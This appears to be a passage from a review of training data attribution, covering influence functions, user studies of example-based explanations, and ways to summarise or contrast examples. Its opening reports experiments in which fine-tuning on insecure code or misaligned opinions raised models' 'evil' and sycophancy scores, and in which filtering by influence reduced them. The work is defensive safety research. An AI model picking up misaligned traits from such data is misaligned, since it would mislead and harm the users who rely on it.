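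Retraining gives better evidence. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, retrained the models, and had another language model grade the answers for evil or sycophancy. Removing examples chosen by concept influence changed these traits more predictably than removing those chosen by ordinary influence. Training on the full insecure code dataset gave an evil score of only about 1 out of 100, but training on a small, high-scoring subset raised it roughly tenfold.

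The advantage was less clear on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When the researchers kept only the safest examples, concept influence did better than ordinary influence once the subset exceeded 10% of the data. For very small subsets it did slightly worse, though within the margin of error. The best results came from a much simpler method that measures how strongly each training example activates the concept, without using gradients. Training on the 5% of examples that this method ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score as the full dataset. The simpler method took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with about 1,170 for concept influence. But it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples in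 the mathematics data, where the flawed text had little obvious connection with the trait.

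## Can people use the selected examples to understand a prediction?

Few studies have shown influential examples to people, so there is little evidence on whether these examples help people understand a prediction. Those studies mostly collected opinions and did not ask people to use the examples. Researchers have more thoroughly tested examples that are similar to the query or typical of a class, and some of these help people catch a model's errors. But influential examples are often neither, so those results may not apply to them.

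### What understanding would look like

To test whether an explanation is interpretable, researchers need something they can measure. There are at least four possibilities:

- People can tell why an example is relevant to the prediction.
- They predict the model's output better with the explanation than without it.
- They notice more of the model's errors.
- They trust the model more when it is right than when it is wrong.

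A person can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If a model labels a photo as a fish and every example shown with the photo is also labeled "fish", a person can guess the model's output from the labels alone, without noticing what the photos have in common. Someone who knows what a fish looks like can also catch an error without learning anything about the model.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a strict version of the prediction test for image classifiers. Participants study five images, each with the model's prediction and an explanation, and then predict the model's output for seven new images. They do this three times, and each person sees only one kind of explanation. The new images come without explanations, so people do well only if they have learned something about the model that applies to other images. The same design would work with influential training examples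 as the explanations.

### Studies of influential examples

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few user studies of examples chosen with influence functions. Its method sorts training examples into four groups, by whether they help or harm the prediction and whether they share the query's label. Users see different groups depending on what they want to know. They see helpful examples with either label for a correct prediction, and all four groups for a wrong one.

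Thirty-three unpaid volunteers, ranging from master's students to professors, rated the explanations on five-point scales. Among those with more machine learning experience, 88% agreed that the explanations helped them understand the model's output, both for correct predictions and for wrong ones. Among those with less experience, agreement fell from 87% for correct predictions to 67% for wrong ones, which most need explaining. Judging by the percentages, each group had about 15 people, so a single answer shifts a result by six or seven points.

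Participants did not have to predict an output or find an error. Nematov and colleagues deliberately did not compare the ratings with those for another method, because they worried that participants would guess which method the researchers preferred. The ratings are also weak evidence about influence scores in particular, because participants may have liked the examples for their similarity to the query. The method keeps only examples with unusually large influence scores, but then chooses among them with a weight of 0.8 on similarity and 0.2 on influence.

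To learn what people would want from such examples, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who use or build machine learning systems in fields such as health care and human resources for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*. None had heard of training data attribution, though they generally liked the idea. A doctor wanted to see cases similar to the current one to judge whether to trust the model, but hardly had time to look at explanations. A developer doubted that any single example from a large dataset would be informative, and was more interested in whole collections of data.

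*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with a survey of 31 model developers. Each used a mock-up debugging tool to investigate one error by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model. They could choose whether the tool showed the effect of removing training examples, changing their labels or giving them ten times the weight. They also chose how to measure the effect and how many examples to see, from one to ten.

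None of the developers chose the setting that most influence research assumes, the effect of removing a single example on the loss. In 64% of cases they asked for ten examples, the maximum, and nobody asked for fewer than three. They were split fairly evenly on how to change the data, and their choice often followed from a guess about the cause of the error. For instance, someone who suspected that the training images were too alike wanted to add more varied ones. Influence functions are of limited use here because they normally rank examples already in the training set. The survey measured preferences, so it doesn't show whether any of these settings would have helped the developers find the cause.

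In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of explanation methods that use real training examples, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) judged that influential examples are harder to interpret than similar ones, although they may be more relevant to the model. They called for user studies to test whether people can use influential examples. The ratings from the AIDE study and the preferences of 31 developers don't settle that question.

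### Studies of similar and typical examples

In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tested whether the choice of examples affects how well people catch a model's errors. They showed 98 native English speakers a model's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Each person judged 36 readings, half of them wrong, using three training examples from the model's predicted class. One group saw the examples nearest to the digit in the network's internal features. The other group saw examples that closely matched a typical digit of that class in its most distinctive parts.

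| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong readings (5 = surely correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of correct readings | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Right judgements about the model | 65% | 70% |
| Wrong judgements about the model | 21% | 17% |
| Time per reading | 15.7 s | 12.9 s |

Typical examples helped people catch errors without making them doubt correct readings. The gap between their ratings of correct and wrong readings grew from 1.52 points to 1.84, so their trust in individual readings more closely matched whether the readings were correct. But questionnaires showed no significant difference in how helpful people found the examples, how much they trusted the system or how satisfied they were. A study that collected only opinions, as the AIDE study did, would have missed the improvement.

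The experiment had no group without examples, so it can't show how much either kind helped. It also gives little evidence that people understood the model, because the final ranking compares each candidate with a typical image of the class and ignores the query. The examples therefore work much like a chart of how people usually write each digit, which would be just as useful for checking a human's reading. An unscaled influence function would often choose badly drawn or mislabelled digits instead.

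A part-prototype network compares regions of an image with prototypes, which are patches stored from training images, such as a bird's beak, and classifies the image by how well they match. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) compared several of these networks on photos of cars, birds and other animals such as cats and wolves, using workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks.

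The workers judged whether a stored patch showed an identifying part of its subject, and whether it showed the same thing as the matching region of the query. They also tried to predict the network's decision from its ten best-matching patches. The table gives the shares of patches they accepted, pairs they found similar and decisions they predicted correctly.

| Network | Clear patch | Similar to the query's region | Decision predicted |
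|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |

People predicted 96% of ProtoPNet's decisions but saw a resemblance in only 40% of its matches. They could predict without looking at the pictures because each patch came with a class number and a confidence level, which let them add up the evidence for each class. This made the task much easier than the one in *Sparks of Explainability*, where people no longer see the explanation when they make their predictions. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the top ten patches were enough to reproduce the network's decision. Only 12% of decisions by ProtoPool's bird classifier met this condition.

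The low similarity scores matter more for influence functions than the high prediction scores do. Even when a network is designed to work by resemblance, people often can't see the resemblance it uses. They may have more trouble with influential examples, which need not resemble the query. The prediction scores are less relevant because a part-prototype network compares every image with its patches to classify it, whereas an ordinary network's training examples affect its predictions only through the parameters learned in training.

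### What makes examples hard to read

Tables are hard to read because each example is a row of numbers. *Influential Instances* calls a printed list of the ten most influential penguins "not very useful" for this reason, even though each penguin has only a few measurements. Each patient in Koh and Liang's hospital data had 127 features, so a list of ten patients would contain 1,270 values. The influence of the four young children was obvious from their scores, but a reader would still have had to notice that they all had the same value in the column marking a child.

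People take in images much faster, but they can easily focus on the wrong feature. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the model is using the colour when it is using the shape. An influence score doesn't help to tell which feature the model is using, because it is a single number for the whole image.

The relevant part of a text example may be one sentence in a long document, or a structure that readers don't notice. In the grammar tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, someone trying to find out how the model learned to use "himself" might not see why "the boy hurt his knee" was relevant.

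A prediction can also depend on far more examples than anyone will read. Yang and colleagues had to remove an average of 303 training reviews to flip a film review's classification. At a minute each, reading them would take about five hours. The few examples at the top may not represent the rest. When Nematov and colleagues used an ordinary influence function to explain why a classifier had marked a message as spam, the top four examples were all very similar spam messages. A reader could learn from them that the classifier had been trained on such messages, but not how it distinguishes spam from other messages.

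### Choosing and summarising examples

One remedy is to describe the influential examples instead of listing them. *Influential Instances* does this for its penguin classifier:

1. Measure each penguin's influence by retraining the model without it.
2. Fit a small decision tree that predicts a penguin's influence from its body measurements.
3. Read the tree's splits as a description of the influential penguins.

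The tree had at most two levels of splits. It showed that penguins with deep bills had the most influence on the model's predictions overall, and that heavy penguins with deep bills had the most influence on one prediction. This is far easier to remember than ten rows of measurements. The method would work equally well with influence scores instead of retraining.

Such a summary is misleading if influence varies as much within each branch as between branches, so the reader should also see how much of the variation the tree explains. The penguin analysis used the absolute size of each effect, which mixes examples that push a prediction up with those that push it down. It also relied on features that people understand. A tree that splits on the brightness of one pixel wouldn't help them, so images and documents would first need descriptions such as their subject, source or length. The chapter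 presents the tree as an illustration and doesn't test it on readers.

Another remedy is to choose a small set of examples that work well together. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, measure how well a set explains a query by trying to rebuild the query's gradient g from the gradients g₁, g₂, … of the selected examples. For a single query, the score is

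$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\left\lVert g - \sum_i t_i\, g_i \right\rVert^2}$$

where the weights t are never negative and add up to 1. A score below 1 means that the set does worse than using no examples at all. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1). Two examples with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 4, because each supplies a part that the other lacks. Two copies of the first example score only 2.

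Schoenegger and Roth tested this on three language models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Common ways of choosing examples, such as taking those with the highest scores, often did worse than choosing at random. This may be partly because the measure penalises long gradients. For instance, a single example with a gradient of (10, 10) points in exactly the right direction, but it scores 0.01 because its weight has to be 1. The measure did correlate with a separate test, in which they trained the model for one more step on the selected examples and checked whether its original answer became more likely.

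Schoenegger and Roth's method starts with the 100 highest-scoring examples and picks a few that are both influential and representative of the 100. This avoids filling the list with near-duplicates, and it made better use of small sets than taking the top scores did. They did not test whether people find the resulting sets more useful, which they note would take dedicated user studies.

### Marking features and showing contrasts

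Marking the relevant part of an example could show readers what to look at. Poché and colleagues describe a method for part-prototype networks that changes one property of an image at a time, such as its hue or shape, and measures how much the network's similarity score changes. The results can show whether a match depends on colour or shape.

A language model's loss on a document is a sum over the document's tokens, so the document's influence score splits exactly into one part per token. Software could highlight the tokens with the largest parts. The highlighting would need careful explanation, because a token's part reflects what the model learned from predicting that token, which may depend on words much earlier in the text.

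Marks on an image can also mislead people. Davoodi and colleagues found that the rectangles ProtoPNet draws around its patches sometimes included part of the bird when the network was responding to the background. They drew tighter outlines instead, and the workers still found most pairs dissimilar. Everyone saw outlined images, so the study doesn't show whether the outlines helped.

A contrasting example, usually a case that closely resembles the query but gets a different prediction, shows readers where the model separates the classes. In *EUCA*, a toolkit for designing explanations for non-experts, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) suggest highlighting the features that differ between the two cases. They developed the toolkit with 32 lay participants, who chose and sorted cards with mock-ups of different kinds of explanation. The mock-ups did not have to match a real model's output, so the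 exercise can help with design but doesn't test whether people understand a model. Real training data may also lack a good contrasting case. Poché and colleagues point out that when data are sparse, the nearest example with a different prediction may be quite unlike the query.

Nematov and colleagues' four groups add contrast to influence scores. In a plain list of influential examples, a dog photo that helps a network recognise a fish looks like a mistake. It makes more sense with a heading to show that the network would have answered "dog" if the query had looked more like the photo.

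In one case, Nematov and colleagues used the groups to investigate why a classifier had mistaken a fish for a dog. People appeared both in the photos that most supported the wrong answer and in those that most opposed it. The researchers suspected that the model associated people with dogs, then found people in other fish photos it had misclassified. This is a good use of influential examples because it produced a guess they could check. But the researchers chose and interpreted the case themselves, so it doesn't show that other users would have reached the same conclusion.

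They also tested whether the method finds examples that reveal a labelling rule. They added 110 French messages to a set of text messages and labelled 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate. For French queries, good explanations should include messages that follow the rule "French means spam" and some that break it. They repeated the test with a rule that short messages containing a question mark are spam. The table shows the share of selected examples that were the right kind.

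| Method | French: follow the rule | French: break the rule | Question mark: follow | Question mark: break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 90% | 88% | 80% |
| Influence function | 93% | 91% | 52% | 74% |
| Rescaled influence (RelatIF) | 59% | 25% | 22% | 10% |

Here, rescaling hid the exceptions that a user would need to see, because the model fitted many of these conflicting messages badly.

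Everyone in the AIDE user study agreed that contrast improved their understanding. Between 60% and 81% found each of the three additional groups of examples useful, depending on their experience and the kind of prediction. But no participants saw only ordinary influential examples for comparison, so these answers show that people liked the contrast, not that it helped them understand more.

### Why approval does not validate a score

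People can judge whether an example seems like a good reason for a prediction, but they can't see whether it affected the model. In the newborn model, most people would probably find the 3.2 kg baby the most convincing explanation for the 3.2 kg query, although the 2.8 kg baby has more influence. People may also reject a dog as an explanation for a fish even when the dog's influence score is correct.

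In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) distinguish an explanation's correctness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its coherence, which is how well it fits what the user already believes. They warn that people may not judge the quality of explanations reliably. A convincing explanation can even have nothing to do with the model. For instance, the raw-input comparison that Hanawa and colleagues tested selects the same examples for a trained and an untrained network, so a user would have no reason to find them less convincing when the network is untrained.

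Choosing attribution methods by how much users like them would therefore favour methods that select training examples resembling the input. Schoenegger and Roth similarly point out that when a whole explanation system is tested on users, it can seem helpful even if the examples it selects are uninformative.

A user study could secretly give some participants the wrong examples, such as random ones from the predicted class or those selected for an untrained network. If these participants rated the explanations as highly as everyone else did, the ratings would only be measuring how plausible the examples looked. Comparison with a group that saw no examples would show whether the real ones helped people predict the model's output or catch its errors. Even if they did, checking the accuracy of the influence scores would still require retraining, because typical examples can help people catch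 errors whether or not they affected the model.
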